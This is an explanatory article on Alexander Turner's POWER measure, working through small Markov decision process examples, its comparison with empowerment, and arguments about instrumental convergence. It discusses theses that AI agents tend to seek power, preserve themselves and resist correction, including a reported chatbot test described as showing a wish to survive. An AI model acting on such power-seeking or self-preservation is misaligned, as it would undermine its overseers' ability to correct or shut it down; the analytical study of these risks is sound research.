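# Measuring an agent's power by the utility it can expect to achieve, and what the measure says about risk

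## What it takes to put a number on an agent's power

POWER is a measure from the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents guided by numerical rewards. It scores how well placed an agent is to achieve its goal when that goal is unknown. Roughly, it is the average, over many possible goals, of the best the agent could do from its present situation. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, published the first version in 2019 and later revised it with four co-authors. He wanted to make precise an older worry that machines with very different goals might all find it useful to gain power.

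The measure reflects the everyday idea that power helps an agent achieve many different goals. Money gives a person power because it helps with most things she might want to do, while handcuffs take power away because they get in the way of activities as different as cooking, painting and catching a train. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) uses both examples and adds the limiting case of an agent that someone has switched off, which has no control over the future and so no power.

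Both judgements hold for most goals, but not all. The handcuffs don't hinder a man who wants only to sit still. A numerical measure of power therefore has to combine scores across goals. This requires a model of the agent's situation, a way to write goals down, and a way to score how well the agent could meet each one.

### A robot with five states

Suppose a robot starts in its charging dock. It can switch itself off there or drive into the hall, and from the hall it can go to the kitchen or the workshop. It can't switch itself back on, and the kitchen and workshop doors lock behind it, so each of these three outcomes is permanent.

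Dock, Hall, Kitchen, Workshop and Off are the *states* of this model. A state describes everything the model includes about the agent's situation at one moment. The choices open to the robot in a state are its *actions*, and the *transition function* gives the next state for each state and action. Here the transition function is deterministic, as in Turner's first version, but more generally it gives the probability of each possible next state. For example, a high threshold might leave the robot stuck in the hall one time in ten. Models of this kind are called *Markov decision processes*, or MDPs. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

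A *reward function* gives the agent a goal by assigning a number to each state. The kitchen goal, for example, assigns 1 to the kitchen and 0 to every other state. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. The robot has a choice only in the dock and in the hall, with two options in each, so there are four policies. Starting from the dock, these policies lead to only three different futures, because a robot that switches itself off never has to choose between the doors in the hall.

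The *discount rate*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much a delay reduces a reward's value. Each step of delay multiplies the value by γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it arrives in one step, 0.81 in two steps, 0.729 in three, and about 0.005 in fifty. Under the kitchen goal, a robot that drives from the dock to the kitchen collects rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on forever. Their discounted sum is 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 + … = 8.1. Without discounting, the sum would be infinite, and a robot that took a year to reach the kitchen would do as well as one that went straight there.

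Turner builds his analysis on counts of how often each future visits each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as rewards. The trip to the kitchen gives 1 for the dock, 0.9 for the hall and 8.1 for the kitchen. Switching off gives 1 for the dock and 9 for Off. The counts for any future add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10, so futures differ only in how that total is divided among the states. The value of a future under any goal is the sum of each state's count multiplied by its reward.

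The *optimal value* of a state is the largest total that any policy can earn from it, for one reward function R:

V*(s₀) = the maximum, over all policies, of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the starting state and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the policy leads to. Where the transitions involve chance, the expected total takes the place of the total.

Which policy is best can depend on γ. If the kitchen has a reward of 1 and Off has a reward of 0.8, then at γ = 0.9 the robot does better to go to the kitchen, which has a value of 8.1 against 7.2 for switching itself off at once. At γ = 0.5 it does better to switch off, with a value of 0.8 against 0.5. The two policies are equally good at γ = 0.8, where the discount for the extra step to the kitchen exactly cancels the kitchen's higher reward. Agents with γ near 1 are called *farsighted*, the word in Turner's title.

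With γ still at 0.9, the table gives the optimal value of four of the states under three goals. Each goal assigns a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest.

| Starting state | Kitchen goal | Workshop goal | Off goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Hall | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 10 |

No single column shows which state is most powerful. The kitchen, for example, is the best state for the kitchen goal but worthless for the other two. Averaging each row with equal weight on each goal gives 8.4 for the dock, 6 for the hall, and about 3.3 each for the kitchen and Off. POWER is an average of this kind, adjusted to remove the reward for the agent's current state and rescale the rest. The ranking depends on the weights, and without the Off goal the hall overtakes the dock, 9 to 8.1.

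### When reward can stand in for utility

Economists and decision theorists usually describe what an agent wants with a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to whole outcomes. A reward function is narrower, because it assigns numbers to individual states and the total is always their discounted sum over time. It can stand in for a utility function when everything the agent cares about shows up in the state, when the value of one moment doesn't depend on what happened at another, and when the agent discounts the future at the constant rate set by γ. A wish to spend as much time as possible in the kitchen, the sooner the better, meets all three conditions.

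A reward on states can't capture a wish to see Paris before Rome, because a traveller standing in Rome is in the same state whether or not she has been to Paris. The modeller can fix this by including the itinerary in the state, which makes the model larger. A discounted sum of rewards can only approximate a goal about how things end. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), for example, gives its model agent a utility function over only the final state of its universe, so how long the agent takes to get there and what happens on the way don't affect its utility. The approximation is good when γ is close to 1 and the agent eventually settles in one state, because the rewards it collects there then far outweigh everything before.

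In the formula, the "reward" R stands for a goal the agent might have, wherever that goal came from. It need not match the reward signal developers use to train a reinforcement-learning system, because the trained system may end up with some other aim. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), sketches a hypothetical future in which agents pursue objectives of their own that correlated with the task reward during training but have little to do with human interests.

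Not everything that acts has a meaningful reward function. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner doubted that maximising an objective is a good model of human goals. He pointed out that one can always construct a reward function that humanity maximises, by assigning 1 to the actual history of the universe and 0 to every other. Such a function fits by definition but is useless. The lack of a meaningful reward function is less of a problem for the power measure than for a theory of motivation, because the measure uses reward functions as a set of test goals. The robot's score at the dock depends on what the robot could achieve *if* it had the kitchen goal, the workshop goal and so on.

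### Power as an ability

On this view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and his co-authors call the view dispositional, and a disposition is something a thing can have without ever displaying it. Just as a wine glass is fragile even while it sits safely in the cupboard, the robot at the dock has its power even while idle. Turner argued for this definition on AXRP by pointing out that the French *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power". He also thought the theorems it led to justified the definition.

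Power over other people is a relation in which one party can get another to do or suffer something the other would not have chosen. A hermit with plenty of food and good books may have a lot of power in the dispositional sense but no power over other people.

### Why researchers wanted a formula

Someone trying to reach a randomly chosen spot on Earth as fast as possible would probably start by driving to the nearest airport. This example from Turner illustrates *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means help with a wide range of final goals. The five-state robot is a simpler example, since leaving the dock is optimal for two of its three goals and switching off is optimal for only one.

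The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro brought the thesis into the discussion of AI risk. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their utility functions against change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless specifically built not to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) explains why an agent would preserve itself. If an agent's goal reaches some way into the future, the agent can often make success more likely by being around to act. It therefore has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own survival.

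Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it brings in human psychology, suggesting an inner tug that willpower might resist. He remarked that filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 Scientific American article by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, still made the charge of anthropomorphism. It argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in the history of violent primates. LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence does not produce that urge any more than horns do, and gave the example of orangutans, which are clever and largely solitary, and whose females do not seek dominance. They also argued that AI systems never went through the natural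 selection that gave animals a survival instinct, so the intelligence of these systems can serve whatever goals their makers set.

This reply to Bostrom misses his argument, at least in part. His argument requires only a goal and some skill at planning, not an instinct, and he agrees that intelligence can serve almost any goal, which is the other main thesis of his paper. But the orangutans are a fair reminder that a clever creature can live without seeking dominance, and the phrase "a wide range of goals" is vague. It leaves open how wide the range is, in what surroundings the claim holds, and how much power the useful step brings. Verbal argument had not settled these questions by 2019 and still has not. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had summed up one chatbot test by saying "They want to survive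 like we do". When asked whether the chatbot has a survival instinct, he began his answer with agents that can create subgoals, which is also Bostrom's argument.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a first formal attempt in 2016 to show why agents would seek resources. They complained that the earlier arguments and the objections to them were purely philosophical. One critic held that intelligence leads naturally to ethics, and another that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent has a pool of resources, and what it can do in a region depends on how much it allocates there. Suppose the agent doesn't care about one region, say the one where humans live, but could run an operation there that uses only spare resources, returns what it uses and yields something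 new, as a solar farm generates more energy than it took to build. Then a plan that includes the operation does at least as well as one that leaves the region alone, and it does better whenever the agent's best plan elsewhere needs the extra resources. The agent also trades and cooperates, but only while that brings in more than taking things by force.

The paper acknowledges that its mathematics is easy and that anyone already convinced by Omohundro would find the theorems trivial. The larger limitation is that the model takes resources as given, assuming that they widen the agent's choices and never hurt it. It therefore cannot explain what makes something a resource, and it does not measure how much better off the agent is for having one.

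Turner came to the problem through more practical work on a method to stop an agent from wrecking its surroundings while it carries out a task. The method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises the agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. In the first experiments, these goals were randomly generated reward functions. The method worked, and an agent that could have shoved a box irreversibly into a corner took the slightly longer way round. Turner told AXRP that he had no formal account of why random goals should relate to damage that people care about. He studied very small MDPs to find out, and saw a direct connection to instrumental convergence.

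The 2019 preprint came out of that work. It covers MDPs with finitely many states and deterministic transitions, and it draws each state's reward independently from the same probability distribution. The final version, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Turner wrote with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli, also allows random transitions and a much wider choice of distributions. Neither version needs a list of resources, because the transitions and the goals determine which positions are powerful, as they did for the robot in the dock. The preprint claimed that its theorems, on a reasonable reading, contradict the sceptics. The final version is more careful about the other kind of power. Turner and his co-authors write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

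It is easy to expect too much of a single number, because "how much power does this agent have?" can mean at least three things. It can mean how good the agent's position is, which we can measure by keeping its skill fixed and comparing the dock with the hall. It can also mean how capable the agent is, which we can measure by leaving the robot at the dock and changing its software. With worse software that never finds the workshop door, its average over the three goals drops from 8.4 to 5.7, though the building has not changed. Finally, it can mean which agent is stronger, and measuring that requires a second robot. The two robots might score exactly the same as long as neither interferes with the other, even if only one of them can reach the other's switch.

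## How the measure is defined and computed

The averages for the five-state robot (8.4 for the dock, 6 for the hall, about 3.3 for each permanent outcome) are one correction away from being POWER scores. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call a figure of this kind the *average optimal value* of a state:

average optimal value of s = E[V*(s, γ)]

V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s for one reward function. E is the average over the goal distribution, with each reward function weighted by its probability. Rewards must be bounded so that the average exists.

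The agent picks the best policy for each goal separately, and the measure then averages the results. If the agent had to commit to one policy before learning its goal, its best choice from the dock would be to switch itself off, which earns 9 under one goal and 0 under the other two, for an average of 3 instead of 8.4.

### From average value to POWER

Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. One is that it includes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't influence. Suppose the robot has only the kitchen and workshop goals, so the average is 9 at the hall and 8.1 at the dock. If both goals also assign a reward of 2 to the dock, the dock's average rises to 10.1 and exceeds the hall's. But the robot collects that 2 for starting at the dock. Every action then takes it away from the dock, and it can't come back.

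The other fault is that the average usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that stays forever in a state with a reward of 1/2 gets a total discounted reward of 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, although its situation is the same. Scores at different discount rates are therefore hard to compare, and there is no finite score for an agent that doesn't discount future rewards.

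The corrected definition removes both faults:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward of the present state, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ puts the remainder on a fixed scale. Without the visit to the present state, the discounted visit counts of any future add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9. Multiplying them by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. For example, the robot's trip from the dock to the kitchen gives the hall a weight of 0.1 and the kitchen a weight of 0.9.

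POWER is therefore an average reward per step. For each goal, it averages the rewards along the best future open to the agent, starting from the next step and giving earlier steps more weight. It then averages the results over the goals. Under the three original goals, the dock has a POWER of 0.93, the hall 0.67, and the kitchen, the workshop and Off 0.33 each.

The definition divides by γ because V* discounts everything after the present state by at least one factor of γ, and the division undoes that first discount. Without it, every state's score would shrink to zero for a very short-sighted agent, even if the state offered many good options for the next step. Turner and colleagues prove an equivalent form of the definition that makes this clear, in which POWER is (1 − γ) times the value the agent can expect from its next state, under the best policy for each goal, averaged over the goals.

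### Three states with random rewards

The robot's three goals were all-or-nothing. Turner and colleagues illustrate the formula with a richer distribution, in which each state has its own random reward, independent of the others and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. This distribution has the highest entropy of any on that range, so using it requires the fewest assumptions about what the agent wants. Each draw is one goal, and its rewards don't change. If a draw gives some room a reward of 0.8, an agent with that goal collects 0.8 every time it is there.

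One example compares three positions. The first is a dead end, which the agent can never leave. The second is a room with a door to another room, and the agent can stay in either for as long as it likes. The third is a room with a balcony, where the agent can stay indoors or go out, but must come back in after one time step.

In the dead end, the agent collects the same reward at every step. The average of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

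With two rooms, the agent spends all its future steps in whichever has the higher reward, so its score for each goal is the larger of two random numbers. The chance that both numbers are below x is x², so the larger one has a probability density of 2x. Its average is the integral of x · 2x from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. (Equivalently, two random points on a line of length 1 cut it into three pieces with an average length of 1/3, so the point further to the right is on average 2/3 of the way along.) The same calculation for n random numbers gives an average of n/(n + 1).

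The balcony needs one more step. Call the room's reward a and the balcony's reward b. If a is at least as large as b, the agent stays indoors and averages a. If b is larger, the agent does best to step out at every chance, and it collects b, a, b, a and so on. With discounting, the balcony then has a weight of 1/(1 + γ) and the room γ/(1 + γ). A single expression covers both cases:

score for one goal = (the larger of a and b, plus γ × a) / (1 + γ)

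The larger of the two has an average of 2/3, and a has an average of 1/2, so the POWER of the room with the balcony is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.588 at γ = 0.9.

| Position | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Room with a balcony | 5.79 | 58.3 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Two rooms | 6.5 | 66.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

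The order is the same in every column because independent draws from one distribution give every state the same average reward, so the subtraction lowers every average by 1/2. The subtraction changes the ranking only when the goal distribution gives some states a higher average reward than others, as it did when both goals rewarded the robot for being in the dock.

The balcony's score falls slightly as γ rises. Near γ = 0 the score is close to 2/3, because the agent cares only about its next step and can choose freely between two places for it. Near γ = 1 the score is close to 7/12, because over a long future the agent can be on the balcony at most half the time.

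### The range of the score and how it moves

A dead end can have a POWER of 1/2, even though an agent there has no power in the everyday sense, because POWER measures how well the agent can expect to do, and an agent without choices still sometimes ends up in a state it likes. In his dissertation, Turner proves that when rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, no state has a POWER below the average reward. If the distribution is also continuous and γ lies strictly between 0 and 1, a state's POWER equals the average only when the state has a single possible future. When rewards are uniform from 0 to 1, the average is 1/2, so a POWER of 1/2 is the minimum and means that the agent has no control over its future.

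The minimum score depends on the reward scale. With rewards from 0 to 10, the dead end would score 5 and the two rooms 6.67. Adding a constant to every reward would shift every score by that constant. So a score means little by itself, and a statement like "this state has a third more POWER than that one" depends on where the reward scale starts. Only comparisons under the same distribution are safe, and even those can change if the modeller picks another distribution.

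POWER can never exceed the highest reward in the model, averaged over goals. Turner and colleagues show that a state reaches this ceiling if the agent can get from there to any state in one step with certainty and can stay in each one. The agent can then move straight to the state with the highest reward and remain there. With nine states and uniform rewards, the ceiling is 9/10. Turner's dissertation shows that, for continuous, independent rewards and γ strictly between 0 and 1, only such states reach the ceiling. In the limit γ = 1, it is enough that the agent is certain to reach any state it chooses eventually and can stay there.

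Between the floor and the ceiling, delay pulls the score down. Suppose a corridor of ten forced steps leads to the pair of rooms. The agent will have the same choice as before, only later. Turner derives the exact effect for a corridor with ℓ steps and independent rewards:

POWER at the entrance = (1 − γ^ℓ) × average reward + γ^ℓ × POWER at the far end

At γ = 0.9, the ten-step corridor lowers the score from 0.667 to 0.558, most of the way to the score of a dead end. At γ = 0.99, the score falls only to 0.651.

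Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is *Lipschitz continuous* in γ, meaning that a change in γ changes the score by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The best policy can switch abruptly, as the robot's did at γ = 0.8 in the choice between the kitchen and Off, but the two policies are equally good at the switching point, so the value of the best one doesn't jump. Continuity also lets the definition extend to γ = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, and to γ = 1, where it would multiply infinity by zero.

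Turner's dissertation also states that the ranking of states stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The proof relies on continuity, which is not quite enough, because two continuous curves can cross infinitely often as they approach a point. The claim does hold for a finite list of goals, such as the robot's, because each state's score is then made up of finitely many ratios of polynomials in γ, and two such ratios can cross only finitely many times.

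If the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one certain step, and all rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards from 0 to 1, the difference is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. This is because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one in one step and then do everything it could have done from there, so it loses at most one step's worth of reward. In a world where the agent can undo every move in this way, a far-sighted agent has nearly the same POWER everywhere. Large differences for such an agent must come from moves it can't easily undo, like the robot's move into Off.

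### Estimating POWER by sampling goals

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand. A grid of nine cells with five actions in each has 5⁹ policies, nearly two million, and a continuous distribution has infinitely many reward functions to average over. The usual method is to sample reward functions, compute the optimal values for each, and average the results. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo did this in 2022 in what they believed were the first experiments on POWER. They drew each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

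They found the optimal values for one reward function with a standard algorithm called *value iteration*. It starts with a guess for every state, say 0, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the reward there plus γ times the best value the agent can expect from the next state. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most about 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99, so far-sighted agents take longer to score.

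Suppose the first draw for the robot gives 0.2 for the dock, 0.6 for the hall, 0.9 for the kitchen, 0.3 for the workshop and 0.7 for Off. At γ = 0.9, the values converge to 9 for the kitchen, 3 for the workshop and 7 for Off. The hall is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.7, since the kitchen is worth more than the workshop. The dock is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 8.7 = 8.03, since the hall is worth more than Off. This draw contributes (8.03 − 0.2)/9 = 0.87 to the dock's POWER and (8.7 − 0.6)/9 = 0.9 to the hall's. One run of value iteration gives a score for every state.

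The hall scores higher than the dock in this draw, but the dock scores higher on average, because Off is sometimes the best outcome and the robot can still choose it only from the dock. For a model this small, integration gives exact values of 0.734 for the dock, 0.667 for the hall and 0.5 for each permanent outcome. The estimate for the dock would typically be off by about 0.02 with 100 draws and about 0.002 with 10,000, so a few hundred draws are enough to tell the dock from the hall. Turner and colleagues also point to code that computes POWER under uniform rewards for small models with deterministic transitions.

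Solving the model takes the most computation, because every sweep of value iteration visits every state. The same problem arises in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which uses a related metric that also covers a wide variety of possible goals but applies to humans and allows for their bounded rationality. The paper gives two methods. The first is backward induction, which starts from the final moment and works back to the present. The second approximates the metric with a form of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Like the sampling method, both start from a given model of the world.

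In their simplest demonstration, Harris and Suo put an agent on a three-by-three grid, where it can stay in place or move up, down, left or right within the grid. It needs four steps to get from the bottom-left corner to the top-right cell, but at most two to get from the centre to any cell. As one would expect, the POWER scores that Harris reports are higher in cells with many others close by, and higher at the centre than in the corners.

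This is easy to check for an agent that cares only about its next step. Turner shows that in the limit γ = 0, POWER is the average of the best reward the agent can expect on the next step. The agent can reach three places in one step from a corner (the corner itself and two neighbours), four from the middle of an edge, and five from the centre. The n/(n + 1) rule gives POWER values of 0.75, 0.8 and 0.833, respectively.

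With a simpler goal distribution, POWER can still be calculated by hand for a more patient agent. Suppose each goal assigns a reward of 1 to a single cell and 0 to the rest, and all nine goals are equally likely. At γ = 0.9, the centre scores 0.956, the edges 0.924 and the corners 0.894. The order is the same, but the gaps are small because the agent can undo every move on this grid, which limits the difference between neighbouring cells to at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the centre can exceed a corner, which is two steps away, by at most 0.02. In the limit γ = 1, all nine cells have the same POWER, which under uniform rewards is the ceiling of 0.9. A heat map of such a grid can show strong colour contrasts even when the scores are nearly equal.

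POWER doesn't always rise as the agent becomes more far-sighted. In the room with the balcony, the optimal value rises with γ, but more slowly than the factor (1 − γ)/γ falls, so POWER falls. Harris says in a footnote that POWER always rises because the optimal value does. POWER does always rise on their grids, where the agent can stay in any cell.

### Empowerment as an alternative

*Empowerment*, a measure of an agent's control over its future, predates POWER. It comes from information theory and is defined without reference to goals. Turner and colleagues take it from a 2014 introduction by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani. An agent's empowerment is the largest possible *mutual information* between its actions and what its sensors register n steps later. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much an observer could learn about one by seeing the other. If the agent's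 actions make no difference to what it later observes, its empowerment is zero.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can bring about in n steps. If the robot's sensors identify its state exactly, its empowerment in the dock is 1 bit for n = 1, because it can reach two states (the hall and Off). For n = 2, it can be in the kitchen, the workshop or Off after two steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In the kitchen, its empowerment is 0 bits for every n. This is arguably a more natural score for a dead end than POWER's 1/2, and computing it doesn't require a goal distribution.

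However, someone has to choose n, and the choice affects the comparison. The dock and the hall tie at 1 bit when n = 1, but the dock is ahead when n = 2. Turner and colleagues object that the choice is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent cares about the future. They also give three cases in which empowerment gives the wrong result.

In the first case, the empowerment of a state depends on whether n is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as n grows. For example, suppose a hub has three side rooms, and each room sends the agent straight back to the hub. From the hub, the agent can reach any of the three rooms after an odd number of steps, which gives 1.58 bits, but only the hub after an even number, which gives 0. POWER does converge as γ approaches 1, because it is continuous in γ all the way to 1. Under uniform rewards, the hub's POWER approaches 0.625 in that limit.

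For the other two cases, Turner and colleagues draw two small networks whose starting states have the same empowerment for every n, although one start gives the agent more control over the whole course of events. For example, a traveller takes one of two trains and then stays for good in one of two hotels. In the first country each train goes to a different hotel, while in the second both trains stop at both hotels. In either country she can be on either train after one step and in either hotel after two or more, so her empowerment is always 1 bit. But suppose she wants to ride the scenic train and stay in the hotel by the sea, and in the first country only the other train goes there. She can then do both only in the second country.

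POWER differs between the two countries. At γ = 0.5, with uniform rewards, the traveller's POWER is 0.617 where each train has its own hotel and 0.667 where she can combine trains and hotels freely. Turner and colleagues prove more generally, for their two networks, that the better-connected start has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, and strictly more when the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution and γ is strictly between 0 and 1. The advantage is small for a patient traveller. At γ = 0.9 the two values are 0.651 and 0.667, and the gap vanishes as γ approaches 1, because the train ride then hardly matters next to an endless stay in the hotel.

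Turner and colleagues mention a good reply to all three cases in defense of empowerment. The problems arise because the n-step formula considers only where the agent is at step n. One could instead measure how much the agent's choice of policy determines its trajectory, the full sequence of states it passes through, and consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state. The traveller then has two possible trajectories (1 bit) in the first country and four (2 bits) in the second. The agent in the hub has three trajectories, one for each side room, however far ahead one looks. The cases therefore count against the n-step formula, but not against the information-theoretic approach as a whole.

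Turner and colleagues still prefer POWER for MDPs because it is defined in terms of optimal value. They don't develop the argument, but the earlier examples suggest two differences that would remain after the repair. The first is that POWER accounts for delay. Adding a ten-step corridor in front of the two rooms doesn't change the number of possible trajectories, so repaired empowerment would be the same at both ends of the corridor. At γ = 0.9, POWER falls from 0.667 at the end next to the rooms to 0.558 at the far end.

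The second difference is which futures count. With two rooms, the agent can stay in the first, move to the second and stay there, or go back and forth forever. Counting trajectories includes all three. But no reward function on states makes going back and forth strictly better than both of the others, since one room always has at least as high a reward as the other. Turner and colleagues call such a future *dominated*, and removing it would leave the agent's POWER unchanged. Whether that is an advantage depends on which goals one considers. An agent that wants variety for its own sake would benefit from going back and forth, but a reward function on these two states can't represent that preference.

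## How the answer depends on the goals, the time horizon and the description of the world

To compute POWER, a modeller has to choose a goal distribution, a discount rate and a list of states. Each choice can change which of two states has more POWER, even if the building and the robot stay the same.

### Goals that favour being switched off

Suppose the five-state robot has the Off goal with probability p, and the kitchen and workshop goals share the remaining probability equally. At γ = 0.9, Off has a POWER of p, the hall 1 − p, and the dock 0.9 + 0.1p. If p is below 1/11, the hall ranks first, because the robot's goal is probably one of the two rooms beyond it and the dock is a step further away. Above 1/11, the dock ranks first. Off overtakes the hall at p = 1/2. At p = 1, the goal is certain to be Off, and Off has a POWER of 1, the highest possible score. The dock ties with it, since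 the robot can switch itself off there in its next step, and the hall scores 0.

Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution that puts all its weight on reward for being shut down gives the shutdown state maximal POWER. A sceptic could conclude that the measure only reflects what the modeller already believed about the agent's goals. In response, Turner and colleagues look for comparisons that hold for most distributions, in a precise sense of "most".

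### Putting the comparison to a vote

Relabelling a goal distribution keeps all its rewards but changes which states get them. The *orbit* of a distribution is the set of all distributions that relabelling can produce from it. In a model with five states, for example, a distribution that always gives a reward of 1 to Off and 0 to every other state has an orbit of five distributions, one for each state that could get the 1.

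To compare two states, one computes the POWER of both under every distribution in the orbit and counts how many distributions give each state more POWER than the other, leaving out ties. The first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions if its count is at least as high as the second's, whichever distribution one starts from.

The dead end, the room with a balcony and the pair of rooms from the earlier example fit into one model with five states, in which the dead end is the state Off. The table gives the POWER of each position at γ = 0.9 under the five distributions in the orbit.

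| State with the reward of 1 | Off | Room with a balcony | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Room with a balcony | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Balcony | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| First of the two rooms | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second of the two rooms | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The off position loses to each of the others by two votes to one. The pair of rooms ties with the room and its balcony, with two votes each.

Proposition 6.6 in the paper gives a condition under which state A has at least as much POWER as state B for most distributions, at every discount rate. The condition is that swapping the labels of some states turns every future open to the agent in B into a future open to it in A, ignoring dominated futures, which are never strictly the best for any goal. If A also offers some further non-dominated future, the reverse is false for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1. This means that for some starting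 distributions, the relabeled versions that give A more POWER than B outnumber those that give B more POWER than A.

An agent in Off has only one future, staying there. If we swap the labels of Off and the first of the two rooms, this becomes staying in the first room, which an agent in that room can do. That agent can also move to the second room and stay there, which is the additional future the proposition requires.

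If Off beats the two rooms under some distribution, swapping the rewards of Off and the first room produces a distribution under which the two rooms beat Off. After the swap, an agent in the first room can do at least as well as it could in Off before. Off now has the first room's old reward, which was no better than what the two rooms offered together. Each distribution that favours Off therefore has a different counterpart that favours the two rooms, so the distributions favouring Off can't outnumber those favouring the rooms.

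The same argument works for the room with a balcony, although the table shows only a tie. The tie breaks if we start from a distribution that gives 0 to one state and 1 to the other four. The pair of rooms then scores 1 under all five relabellings, because at least one of the two rooms always has a reward. The room with a balcony scores 0.53 when the room itself is the state without a reward and 1 under the other four relabellings, so the pair of rooms scores higher under one relabelling and lower under none.

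If every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, relabelling the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member. A comparison that holds for most of the orbit must then hold for that distribution. This is why the dead end, the balcony and the two rooms had the same order at both discount rates under uniform rewards.

The vote doesn't justify a ranking of all the states. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that their comparisons hold only pair by pair, because the majority may consist of different members of the orbit each time. In the table, the full order from Off up to the two rooms holds only in the last two rows, a minority of the orbit. The vote also doesn't measure how much the states' scores differ. For the five-state robot at γ = 0.9, the dock and the hall get two votes each in the orbit of the Off goal, but the dock's average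 score across the orbit is 0.58 and the hall's is 0.4.

The paper also describes the symmetries that proposition 6.6 needs as hard to satisfy. The proposition doesn't even cover the robot's hall and Off, because a robot in the hall has to leave it and a robot in Off stays there from the start, and no relabelling turns one pattern into the other. Proposition 6.12 is easier to apply, but it holds only in the limit γ = 1, and it compares only where the agent can end up. A robot in the hall can end up in the kitchen or the workshop, while a robot in Off can only stay in Off, so the hall has at least as much power as Off in this limit.

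### Counting goals is not the same as weighing them

The vote weights every relabelling equally. Turner and colleagues concede that some members of an orbit may be more likely in practice than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that designers may still find it hard to avoid members that reward harmful power-seeking.

This concession matters a great deal for any forecast. If designers only ever reward a robot for using little electricity, every goal they write makes Off the best state. The relabelled goals that favour other states are more numerous and easy to define, but nobody builds a robot that has them.

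One defence is that relabelled goals are not much more complicated than the originals, because a program that computes a reward can be made to compute the relabelled reward by adding an instruction to swap two states. But a slightly more complicated goal can still be far less likely. If each additional bit of program halves a goal's probability and the swap takes 20 bits to write, this argument shows only that the relabelled goal is at least about a millionth as likely as the original.

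Turner writes in the abstract of his dissertation that his theorems suggest an agent would very probably resist correction, since most agent goals conflict with ours. Going from "most" to "very probably" requires an assumption about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorems do not provide one.

### Short-sighted and far-sighted agents

Changing the discount rate can reverse a ranking even when the goals stay the same. For example, a pair of rooms can rank above or below the entrance to a ten-step corridor that leads to nine rooms. Once the agent reaches the nine rooms, it can stay where it is or move to any other in one step. Under independent uniform rewards, the pair of rooms has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate. By the corridor formula, the entrance has a POWER of 0.5 + 0.4γ¹⁰, which is 0.639 at γ = 0.9 and 0.862 at γ = 0.99. The entrance has the higher POWER when γ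 is above about 0.916.

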